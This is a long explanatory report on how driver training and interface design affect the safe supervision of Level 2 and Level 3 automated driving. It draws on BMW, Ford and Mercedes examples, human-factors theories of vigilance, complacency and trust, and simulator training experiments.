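# Driver Training and Interface Design as Safety Measures for Automated Driving

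## What drivers must do in a partly automated car

Driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for sustained periods. It is now an ordinary feature of new cars, but nearly every private car that has it still depends on a driver who knows what the system cannot do and takes control in time. Carmakers and others can help that driver through training and interface design. Training teaches the driver about the system through a manual, a video or practice. Interface design shapes what the driver sees, hears and feels while the system is running, through displays, alerts, cameras that track the driver's gaze and the behaviour of the steering wheel. How much either can achieve depends on the driver's job, which can change several times in one trip.

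### One trip in one car

The BMW 7 Series that went on sale in Germany in 2024 combines a hands-free system that the driver must supervise with a system that lets the driver look away. BMW was the first maker to win approval to put both in the same car, according to BMW Group's June 2024 press release, *Road to autonomous driving*. Suppose a commuter takes one into Munich on a weekday morning.

The commuter drives the car on the streets near home. The car may brake briefly by itself if somebody steps into the road, but the commuter is still driving.

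On a larger road, the commuter switches on the steering and lane assistant. The car now keeps to its lane, holds a speed and leaves a gap to the vehicle in front. This is partial automation, or Level 2. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road the whole time, because they are still entirely responsible for spotting trouble.

On motorways with a barrier between the carriageways, the car's Highway Assistant lets the driver take both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. It can also suggest a lane change, which the driver confirms by glancing at the exterior mirror. The system is still Level 2, so the driver must watch the traffic and be able to take the wheel at any moment. A camera checks that the driver is attentive.

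Near the city, traffic thickens and the speed drops below 60 km/h. A symbol behind the steering wheel shows that another system, Personal Pilot L3, is available, and the driver presses a button to start it. This is conditional automation, or Level 3, which lets the driver look away from the road. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* mentions editing e-mails and streaming videos on the central display. The driver's only remaining duty is to take over within a few seconds when the car gives a visual and acoustic signal, for instance because of roadworks. If the driver does not react, the car brings itself to a controlled stop.

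The last change is by far the largest, and the hardest to see from the passenger seat, because the car steers and the driver's hands are idle both on the open motorway and in a traffic jam. Spending ten seconds on an e-mail is a dangerous lapse on the open motorway, whereas in a jam the customer has paid €6,000 to be able to do it.

### Levels and names

SAE International, a standards body for automotive engineers, defines six levels of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives everywhere). Only Levels 2 and 3 matter much for a driver who has to take over. A level applies to the feature running at a given moment, not to the car, so the commuter's BMW passes through several in an hour. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, whatever the driver is actually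 doing. Somebody who stops watching the road at Level 2 still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that at Levels 0 to 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Level 3 and above. Its 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", according to the trade magazine Assembly. Few people outside the standards world follow this usage. Market analysts write of "Level 2 autonomy", and BMW Group, in a guide for customers, calls Level 2 "partially automated driving". The same guide calls Level 3 "highly automated", but "high driving automation" is SAE's name for Level 4. A buyer who compares a brochure with the standard could therefore mistake a Level 3 car for a Level 4 one. The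 term "driving automation" avoids this confusion because it covers these systems at any level.

### Noticing alone, and being asked

A takeover is the driver's resumption of control, whether or not the car asked for it. That last qualification divides the subject in two.

At Level 2 the driver has to notice problems without relying on the car for a warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system with hands-on and hands-free modes, works. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors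 have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Collision warning and emergency braking are separate systems and may still react, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. A driver who approaches a stalled car at night may therefore get no warning.

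At Level 3, the car issues a takeover request to tell the person in the driver's seat to take over. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the person must be in control. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". They need not watch the road but must stay awake, within reach of the controls and able to notice the request. When it comes, they must stop whatever they were doing, look up, work out what the traffic is doing and act within the time budget.

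Level 2 cars give plenty of alerts too, but many of these are about the driver. If a BlueCruise driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds continuously, the car alerts the driver to look back. This reminder does not mean that there is anything ahead. More importantly, the absence of an alert does not mean that the road is clear. In a Level 3 car, the driver may keep reading as long as there is no alert. A driver who carries that habit over to Level 2 has misunderstood the system, and in the commuter's BMW, pressing a button is enough to switch between the two levels.

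### What the driver has to know

Every system is designed for certain roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which are called its operational design domain. The domain of BMW's Level 3 system was small, covering German motorways with separated carriageways at up to 60 km/h. It excluded construction zones, toll plazas, rain, and wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG, a news site about the brand. The car showed when the system was available, so drivers did not have to memorise these limits.

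The limits on where Level 2 systems can be used are less clear-cut. Ford limits hands-free BlueCruise to certain mapped highways, which it calls Blue Zones, and to 80 mph. The hands-on mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, if the car detects lane markings on both sides and the lane is wide and straight enough. A work zone does not by itself switch off either mode, though a closed or narrowed lane usually will. The car will therefore keep steering in some places where it performs poorly, and the driver has to know which places those are.

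A driver's mental model is what the driver believes about what the system does, when it fails and who is responsible. It can be wrong through little fault of the driver's. The Mach-E owner's manual warns that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but, as the NTSB points out, it does not mention that the car does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Below that speed the car can brake for them, so an owner who has seen it stop behind a queue of cars in town will probably expect the same on the motorway. A mistaken mental model can lead to overreliance, which means depending on a system more than its abilities justify. Drivers who know the system's limits can also rely on it too much and stop watching.

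The driver's mental model also has to include which mode is on. If a Mach-E driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and passes 80 mph, the car automatically changes to hands-on mode. The driver must then hold the steering wheel, and a different icon on the instrument panel shows the change.

A secondary task is anything the driver does besides driving, such as using a phone. Conditional automation is meant to allow such tasks, but a driver using partial automation must not do any that take their eyes off the road, even when their hands and feet have little to do.

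### The available measures

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, lists most of the kinds of training that researchers have tried. These are not necessarily the ways drivers actually learn.

- Owner's manuals explain in writing what the system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it fails.
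- Videos show the system at work, and some stop to put questions to the viewer.
- In a dealer demonstration, a member of staff explains the system to the buyer in the car.
- Simulator practice lets a driver meet a failure without danger.
- In-car tutorials teach the driver through the car's own screen and controls.

The remaining measures are part of the car's design.

- Mode displays show which system is running and whether the driver's hands are needed.
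- Takeover requests tell the driver, usually by light and sound, to resume control.
- Driver monitoring systems use sensors to infer from gaze, head position or hands whether the driver is attentive.
- Attention reminders tell the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel.
- Lockouts stop an inattentive driver from using the system for a while after repeated reminders.
- Cooperative steering lets the driver adjust the car's path without switching the automation off.
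- Limits on engagement prevent the driver from using the system on roads or at speeds that it cannot handle.

Cooperative steering is probably the least familiar of these. In some cars a firm turn of the wheel switches the automation off, so a driver who steers that way to give a cyclist more room loses its help. BlueCruise accepts the driver's steering as long as the car stays in its lane. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, found that Mercedes's newest Level 2 system lets drivers nudge the car through situations that other systems would handle poorly.

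The measures do not replace one another. A reminder can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it won't teach the driver that the car does not respond to stalled vehicles. A good video might teach that, but it won't keep the driver attentive two hours into a dull journey. Limits on engaging the system require the least from the driver, since nobody can be misled by a system that is off, but they also take away some of what the customer paid for.

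### How common the systems are

Partly automated driving has spread furthest in China. The country's industry ministry said that 70% of new passenger cars in the first half of 2026 had combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). More than 30% had a version that also follows a navigation route.

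Market analysts at JATO found that 35% of new cars in Europe's five largest markets had Level 2 automation in 2025, up from 22% in 2022. Britain had the highest share, at 48%.

The American figures are older and do not agree. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with the federal road safety regulator. Its *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) reported Level 2 on 33.8% of model year 2023 vehicles, up from 14% three years earlier. The nine carmakers in PARTS cover about 80% of the market but do not include Tesla. Counterpoint Research (2022) put the share higher, at 46.5% of sales in the first half of 2022. Part of the gap may come from how Level 2 was defined. PARTS let carmakers decide which vehicles qualified, and in the same data 53.9% of vehicles had lane centring and 68.2% had adaptive cruise control, the two features that make up Level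 2. Between a third and a half of new American cars seem to have had Level 2 in 2023, and the share is probably higher now.

Hands-free systems are rarer. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* reports them in 10% of cars sold in China in 2025 and 6% of those sold in the United States. Mainland China prohibits hands-free driving (S&P Global, 2026), so the Chinese figure can only be a count of cars capable of it.

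These figures are all shares of new cars, and none measures how often owners switch the systems on. The share of all cars on the road that have these systems changes much more slowly. The National Safety Council cites a forecast that 19% of registered American vehicles will have adaptive cruise control with lane centring by 2027. For Europe, Collision Repair Mag's *Complications Ahead* reports an estimate of just over 26 million vehicles at Level 2 or higher by the end of 2026, which works out at roughly 6% of the fleet.

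Carmakers have almost stopped selling Level 3 systems. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* named only three models that offered one, the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS, and both makers have dropped it from the revised versions. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW blames weak demand and is still developing the technology. Mercedes plans to skip Level 3. Its technology chief expects series production of Level 4 cars only after 2030, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Anyone who wants one of these Level 3 systems today has to find a pre-revision car, and BMW's system works only with connected services that the company sold for two years at a time.

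Level 3 systems were barely available in the United States. Mercedes introduced one, Drive Pilot, in Nevada and California in 2023 for $2,500 a year, so Zhang and colleagues were not quite right when they wrote in May 2025 that no Level 3 system was on the American market.

Mercedes now sells a Level 2 system in place of Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road in traffic jams. The new system will assist drivers from door to door, but they must watch the road the whole way. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that drivers will have to keep their hands on the wheel in American cities, but from spring 2027 will be able to take them off on approved highways at up to 85 mph.

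## Theory: why people supervise automation badly

Suppose a driver in hands-free mode comes up behind a stalled car at night, the automation does not slow down, and the driver brakes too late. The cause may have been ignorance, if the driver believed the car would always stop by itself. It may have been inattention, if the driver knew the car might not stop but was no longer taking in the road after an hour of empty motorway. Or it may have been deliberate misuse, if the driver knew the risk, was alert and chose to answer a message.

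Teaching ought to help with ignorance. It helps much less with inattention, which drivers don't choose, or with deliberate misuse, where the driver already knows the facts. A driver who misuses the system on purpose is weighing a gain against a risk, so a lockout, which takes away the gain, seems more promising than more teaching.

Most of the theory comes from control rooms and cockpits, where the supervisors were trained professionals. Drivers get far less training, so if anything the problems should be worse in cars.

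### The work that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator must still do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated ones. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, but the argument applies fairly directly to cars.

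Once automation handles routine control, the operator's manual skill decays, especially the sense of when and how hard to act. A formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also lacks a current understanding of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver may have only seconds. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual from an operator whose skill has decayed.

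Training should therefore rely on practice rather than explanation. Bainbridge thought that people would understand and remember little classroom teaching without practical exercises, and suggested that operators have some hands-on control in every shift. Drivers could similarly drive part of the journey manually. They cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so practice should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

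The time available to respond matters most for design. A person can work out what to do if a failure leaves several minutes, but Bainbridge argued that the response has to be automatic if the failure leaves only a few seconds and comes without warning. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing problem hides it. For instance, if a car steers steadily against a strengthening crosswind, its driver may barely notice the wind until the system reaches its limit.

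### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In Mackworth's clock test, observers watched for rare signals on a simulated radar display. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on tank crews, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

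Bainbridge's conclusion from such studies, that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", is too strong. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, plots results from three laboratories where observers still caught more than half the signals at the end of a session. But those signals came about 30 times an hour, and people miss a larger share when signals are rarer.

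The decline has three rival explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. Signal detection theory treats each observation as a quantity of evidence, which is higher on average when a signal is present. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the difference between the average evidence with a signal and without one, divided by the standard deviation, which is the same in both cases. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a signal. With a *d′* of 2 and a criterion halfway between the averages, an observer detects 84% of signals and gives a false alarm 16% of the time when there is no signal. If the criterion rises to the average for signals, detections fall to 50% and false alarms to about 2%, although sensitivity is unchanged.

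The decline could come from sensitivity lost to fatigue or from a stricter criterion, which may be a sensible response to learning that signals are rare. The observer may also have stopped paying attention, by looking away or daydreaming. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. Stronger signals and rest should help with lost sensitivity, and information about where hazards are likely should help with a criterion that has become too strict. A camera can detect a driver looking away, but daydreaming is harder to detect.

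Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling drivers in a manual to stay alert at all times is therefore unlikely to help much. Practice is more promising. People who first practised with frequent signals later did better even when signals became rare, and in one experiment several hundred practice trials made detection automatic enough that performance held steady.

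*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions and missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught these failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability.

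The likely mechanism is a shift of attention. Because the automation behaves consistently, the operator checks it less, spends the time on other tasks, and misses the errors that would have prompted more checking. Lee and See (2004) report in their review, *Trust in automation*, that the result held with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In another experiment, people became substantially better at catching failures after the monitoring task was handed back to them for ten minutes. A trusting temperament does not seem to be the cause. When reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

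These findings are in tension with the vigilance research. A driver might benefit from having something mild to do if monotony is the main problem, but should have nothing else to do if competing tasks are. The laboratory evidence does not settle this, since making a vigilance task more complex removed the decrement in some experiments and worsened it in others. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews evidence that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Going back to doing the task manually for a while appears to work better than more practice at supervising.

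### Trust that matches the system

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people go wrong with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means overreliance, and Lee and See apply the word even to people who violate the system's assumptions inadvertently. A driver who reads e-mail because they mistakenly believe Level 3 is on is misusing the system in this sense.

Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, and false alarms are a common cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that a collision warning sounds once every 10,000 miles for a real danger and once every 100 miles when there is none. The driver hears 100 false warnings for every real one and will probably learn to ignore them all or switch them off. A designer can reduce false alarms by making the warning less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Ford faced the same trade-off with stationary vehicles at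 high speed.

Abuse is a designer's or manager's error: automating a function without regard for how this affects the person using it. Abuse can lead to misuse or disuse. Blaming a driver for overreliance makes less sense if the designer created a job that encourages it.

Lee and See focus on trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour, so a driver can trust a system and still not use it. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the system can do. It has good resolution if it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and good specificity if it attaches to a particular function or situation rather than the whole car. If a driver trusts a Mustang Mach-E equally at 50 and 75 mph, their trust has poor resolution and specificity,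 because the car's response to stationary vehicles changes between those speeds.

Trust and distrust also reinforce themselves. Drivers who distrust automatic steering don't rely on it enough to learn that it is good, while drivers who trust it watch less and miss its errors. Two drivers who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up at opposite extremes. Trust also takes time to adjust. The simplest model of this is *dT/dt = (C − T)/τ*, where *T* is trust, *C* is the capability that the person has observed and *τ* sets how slowly trust adjusts. In one laboratory study, a time-series model of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in reliance. If *τ* is hours or days, trust cannot keep up with a car that drives from an easy motorway into roadworks within a minute.

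Training should therefore cover where and why the system fails, as well as how to operate it. People keep using a faulty system if they know about the fault beforehand, and small unpredictable faults damage trust more than large constant ones, which should ease any worry carmakers have that such training will put buyers off. The display should show how the current situation affects what the system can do. Lee and See advise designing for appropriate trust, "not greater trust", and think that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can predict it.

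### Out of the loop, or in the wrong mode

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) describes how people who oversee automation lose situation awareness and fall "out of the loop". They monitor less, whether they mean to or not. They get different feedback, as when a driver no longer feels the road through the wheel. They also take in information passively, so they understand it less well than they would if they were making the decisions.

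In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. The most likely reason for their lower awareness was passive processing, and the level of control people kept had a large effect. This favours designs that keep the driver doing part of the driving, such as cooperative steering. Classroom training should help little, because it leaves the driver's role just as passive.

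Looking at the road does not guarantee awareness. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, cite evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel correlate only weakly with a safe takeover. Their own model of the first seconds of a takeover includes errors in judging distance, heightened sensitivity to objects that approach rapidly, and a delay between decision and action, none of which a camera that checks gaze can remove.

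Mode confusion is a narrower problem. The system changes mode, sometimes without a command, while its visible behaviour stays much the same, and the person keeps following the rules of the old mode. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots that angle is roughly 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended.

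The BMW commuter who keeps reading after the car switches from Level 3 to Level 2 is making the same kind of mistake. Training can teach drivers that the modes exist and what each requires, but the display has to show which one is currently on. Endsley recommends making modes and their limits conspicuous and supporting the driver through unexpected returns to manual control.

### How a better system makes a worse supervisor

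Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general problem the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it become less aware and less able to take over.

A hypothetical driver covers 1,000 automated miles a month at an average of 50 mph. One version of the car needs correcting every 8 miles, and a better version every 10,000 miles. The better rate is invented, but one fault every 8 miles is plausible for an immature system. Endsley reports that test cars in California in 2017 averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements at Mercedes-Benz, 22.4 at Delphi and 5,596 at Waymo, though a disengagement is not quite the same as a fault.

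| | One fault per 8 miles | One fault per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a month | 125 | 0.1, or one in ten months |
| Faults in a year | 1,500 | 1.2 |
| Driving time between faults | about 10 minutes | 200 hours |
| Chance of a month without a fault | practically nil | about 90% |

The driver of the less reliable car has to correct it about four times a day, which keeps them in practice. They also have a good reason to watch the road, and they soon learn which bends and lane markings cause trouble. The driver of the more reliable car gets almost no practice, and nearly every time they check the road, they find that they didn't need to.

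Experience cannot correct this. If faults occur independently, the better car has a 37% chance of going ten months without one, and its driver then cannot tell whether it fails every 10,000 miles or every million. The car still needs a supervisor. Endsley reports that human drivers crashed once per 491,641 miles in 2015, so if every uncorrected fault led to a crash, the better car would, unsupervised, crash about 49 times as often as human drivers did.

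### The case that people adapt sensibly

The better car can still be safer to use, because it has only one fault for every 1,250 in the poorer car. If the driver of the poorer car misses one fault in 500, they miss three a year, while the driver of the better car would miss only 1.2 a year even if they missed every fault. The conundrum concerns the chance of catching a given fault, but safety depends on the number and severity of the faults that drivers miss. The comparison would reverse if the poorer car's faults were mostly small drifts and the better car's were mostly failures to respond to stalled vehicles at motorway speed.

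Lee and See report Neville Moray's argument that sparse monitoring can be optimal. A look is worth taking if *pL > c*, where *p* is the chance that a fault needs action, *L* is the loss that the look would prevent and *c* is the effort it takes or the time it takes from other things. As *p* falls, a sensible person looks less often and will occasionally miss something. This is a fair objection to treating every glance away as complacency. The argument is weaker for cars because the driver has to know *p*, which varies from road to road and which drivers have almost no chance to learn in a reliable car. If Moray is right, teaching drivers where the system fails should be more useful than the vigilance account suggests, because they could save their attention for those places.

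Lower workload can also help. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. By analogy, driving automation may help in dense, confusing traffic by freeing attention, but do harm on an empty motorway. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects more broadly that the field of human factors treats variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of its own solutions would work without it.

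*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulator that the type of hazard affected drivers' takeovers more than secondary tasks did. But the tasks were conversation and a memory exercise, which did not require drivers to look away from the road, so the result offers little reassurance about phone use.

To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to know whether drivers look up more as conditions get worse, and whether they do so before trouble starts. If drivers adapt sensibly, they should look up more where the risk is higher. If the vigilance account is right, they should detect fewer faults as time passes, even on stretches they know to be risky. Telling drivers how often faults actually occur, and where, would help to separate the causes. Drivers who then start catching the faults had missed them because they didn't know the risk, while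 those who watch the right places but still miss faults are inattentive. Drivers who know the risk and look away only when they aren't being monitored by camera are choosing not to supervise.

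## Experiments on driver training

If the theory is right, teaching should help drivers understand what a system does and practice should help them take over faster, but neither should help much when their attention has drifted. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly in simulators. Some training programmes explain where the system fails. Others stress drivers' responsibilities, quiz them and correct their answers, or have them practise taking over.

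Nearly all of these training programmes raise scores on a knowledge test. Far fewer change how people drive, and most of those that do deal with situations where the car prompts the driver to take over or to decide whether to switch on the automation.

### Correcting drivers' answers

In May 2025 Zhang and colleagues published two experiments, each with a separate group of 60 people. In the first, all participants watched a video about three systems: adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance (which steers only when the car drifts towards a lane line) and Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist, a Level 2 system. The video showed how to switch each system on and off, what its icons mean and where it works badly, for instance in fog or poor light or on sharp bends.

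Twenty people received only this baseline training. Another 20 also learned about overtrust, fading awareness of the road and the false belief that automation makes it safe to use a phone. Everyone took a knowledge test before the video, but only the remaining 20 received feedback on it. A computer marked their wrong answers and showed the right ones, then an experimenter talked each person through their mistakes.

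Training with feedback raised scores on adaptive cruise control by 29 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline training and 11 for the version about driver issues. This comparison overstates the benefit of feedback, because the test after the video repeated the questions from the test before it, and the feedback group had already seen the answers. That group also started lowest, rising from 62% to 91%, while the baseline group rose from 70% to 82% and the driver-issues group from 75% to 86%. Feedback made almost no difference for the Level 2 system, where scores rose by 16 points, compared with 15 for the baseline.

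Participants then drove nine simulator scenarios of up to two minutes each. They had to switch on the system specified in on-screen instructions and switch it off when they thought it had reached a limit. In every group, between 68% and 72% of decisions were correct. Reaction times did not differ reliably between the groups either.

The scenario affected drivers' decisions far more than the training did. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers correctly switched off the cruise control, but only 43% did so in a dark tunnel, and only 48% switched off lane keeping when the lane lines faded. Some drivers also stopped using the Level 2 system unnecessarily, with only 58% correctly deciding to keep using it on a moderate motorway bend that was within its limits.

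This is decent evidence against a large effect on decisions, but weak evidence against a modest one. Each group made 160 scored decisions. If these were all independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ten percentage points either way. The actual margin is wider because each driver made eight of the decisions. The experiment also had no untrained group. Every driver had learned the systems' limits from the video, so the experiment tested what feedback and driver issues add to such a video, but not whether the video itself helped.

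Another difficulty with the scoring is that the simulated systems never failed. Drivers who left the cruise control on in the tunnel lost a mark, even though the car held its speed as before. In debriefs, a few participants said they had left a system on because nothing was visibly wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that people may well do the same on real roads, where a system often keeps working for a while outside the conditions it was built for. If so, the low scores are realistic, and drivers learn from each uneventful tunnel to see the warning in the video as exaggerated.

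One result favoured the training about driver issues. People who received it varied less in their lane position (the standard deviation was about 6 to 9 cm lower), possibly because they were driving more cautiously. But they did not make better decisions or react faster, so this result is only weak support for the training.

### Screen or car, watching or doing

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the content the same and varied how people learned it. Half the participants learned from a video and half in a Hyundai Elantra on a one-mile test track. Within each half, some watched a demonstration and others practised. Those practising with the video answered questions about clips of driving, while those practising in the car drove three laps, one for each system, through a mock work zone and a sharp bend. All four groups, of 15 people each, then drove nine scenarios in the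 simulator.

| Training | Knowledge of partial automation before | Knowledge after | Correct decisions, out of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, demonstration | 74% | 81% | 96 (71%) |
| Video, practice | 80% | 93% | 94 (70%) |
| Car, demonstration | 79% | 96% | 90 (67%) |
| Car, practice | 76% | 90% | 92 (68%) |

Training in the car raised knowledge more than video did, mainly because people learned more from a demonstration when they watched it from the passenger seat than on a screen. The differences in decisions between groups were well within what chance would produce, although the group that learned least about partial automation made slightly more correct decisions than any other.

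Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may prepare drivers for situations like those on the track, while video may prepare them for a wider range. The counts only weakly support the first suggestion. On a sharp bend with partial automation, 29 of the 30 people trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. On a sharp bend with cruise control alone, 18 people trained in the car and 19 trained by video decided correctly. In the work zone, the counts were 18 and 17, respectively.

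More surprisingly, people who had practised in the car reacted more slowly than those who had only watched from the passenger seat. When the cruise control reached a limit, they took 10.0 seconds on average to respond, compared with 5.6 for those who had watched. Zhang and colleagues think that handling an unfamiliar system in a real car may have overloaded the learners. The difference could also be a fluke, since they made dozens of comparisons and timed only the drivers who responded correctly. The learners also drove just one lap per system on an empty track, which is much less practice than Bainbridge had in mind.

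People who practised in the car trusted the systems less than people who practised with the video, with average trust scores of 52 and 66. However, they rated the systems as more useful than people who had only watched a demonstration in the car did. Drivers who have felt a system struggle can apparently trust it less and still find it useful.

The one real failure this time was in the heavy traffic scenario, where the cruise control did not keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Of the 60 drivers, 54 made the right decision, but eight of the 60 drives ended in a collision, in some cases because the driver braked too late. Another 12 collisions happened on the sharp bend with cruise control. The drivers had apparently not anticipated the bend, or had expected the car to slow down for it, although their training that same day had warned them not to rely on the system on sharp bends.

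Older comparisons of video and practice, as reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, do not establish which works better. Singer and Jenness (2020) found that people used General Motors' Super Cruise better after practice in a car than after a manual or a video, though their knowledge was no better. Zahabi and colleagues (2020) found that a video improved women's driving more, while simulator practice improved men's more. Researchers would need to replicate that result before anyone designed a course around it.

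### Owner's manuals and the decision to switch on

Carmakers already provide training in the form of the owner's manual. In 2019 Boelhouwer and colleagues reported that information based on manuals did not help drivers of partially automated cars decide when to take over. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a study by Forster and colleagues that year found that a manual and an interactive tutorial both improved people's knowledge and performance, and that the tutorial prepared them better for the change from Level 2 to Level 3.

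A later trial at the University of Southampton, *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023), tested the manual more fairly because it included people with no training. The car had some Level 4 abilities, meaning that on good roads it could drive itself and reach a safe stop without the driver's help. In middling conditions the driver had to do some monitoring. Since the driver did not have to take over, the training concentrated on when to switch the automation on.

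Fifteen people received only a spoken description of what the system could do. Another 15 read a nine-page manual. The last 15 took an online course with 20 video clips of road scenes. For each clip, they judged whether the automation would be safe to use and then read the correct answer. The course also taught a sequence of steps: recognise, understand, decide, prepare and act.

In the simulator, the car announced that the automation was available and gave the driver two minutes to accept or decline. It offered the automation even when conditions were unsuitable, which a real Level 4 car should not do. The table gives the number of drivers, out of 15, who decided correctly.

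| Conditions | No training | Manual | Online course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway in the country | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Clear motorway, busier and built up | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Debris | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Glare | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| All five, out of 75 | 43 | 55 | 57 |

Drivers who received either kind of training did better than those who received none, and the two kinds did not differ reliably. But nearly all of the gain came from glare. With glare excluded, the totals were 40, 41 and 44 out of 60.

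Glare is a special case because drivers' common-sense assumptions about it can be wrong. Some untrained drivers assumed that the car's sensors would work if they themselves could see, or that the sensors would work better than their eyes. One sentence in a manual is enough to correct that belief, and drivers can hardly miss glare when it occurs.

The results for potholes were different. Of the 11 untrained drivers who wrongly switched the automation on, seven had noticed the damaged surface and thought it would not matter. Ten drivers who had taken the course also wrongly switched it on, but none of them mentioned the surface when explaining their decision. Merriman and colleagues did not track the drivers' eyes, so they cannot say whether these ten saw the potholes. The most likely explanation is that they had learned from the course that a bad surface matters but did not notice they were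 driving on one.

Drivers who took the course gave fuller reasons and found the decisions less mentally demanding than those who read the manual, although the other five workload ratings did not differ. The course took about 45 minutes, while most people finished the manual in 15. On these figures, a carmaker that cared only about correct decisions would have little reason to replace the manual with the course. It would also want to make sure that people read the manual, since these participants read it with a researcher reminding them how much time they had left.

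This does not quite contradict Boelhouwer and colleagues, who asked drivers to decide whether to take over. In Southampton, drivers received a question from the car at a marked moment and had plenty of time to answer.

### Limits or responsibilities

Drivers may not need a full list of a system's limits, which can be long. DeGuzman and Donmez compared training that explains these limits with training that explains the driver's responsibilities. In 2022 they found the responsibility training just as effective at improving knowledge and encouraging people to rely on the system appropriately. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the study used videos and asked about intentions, rather than having participants drive.

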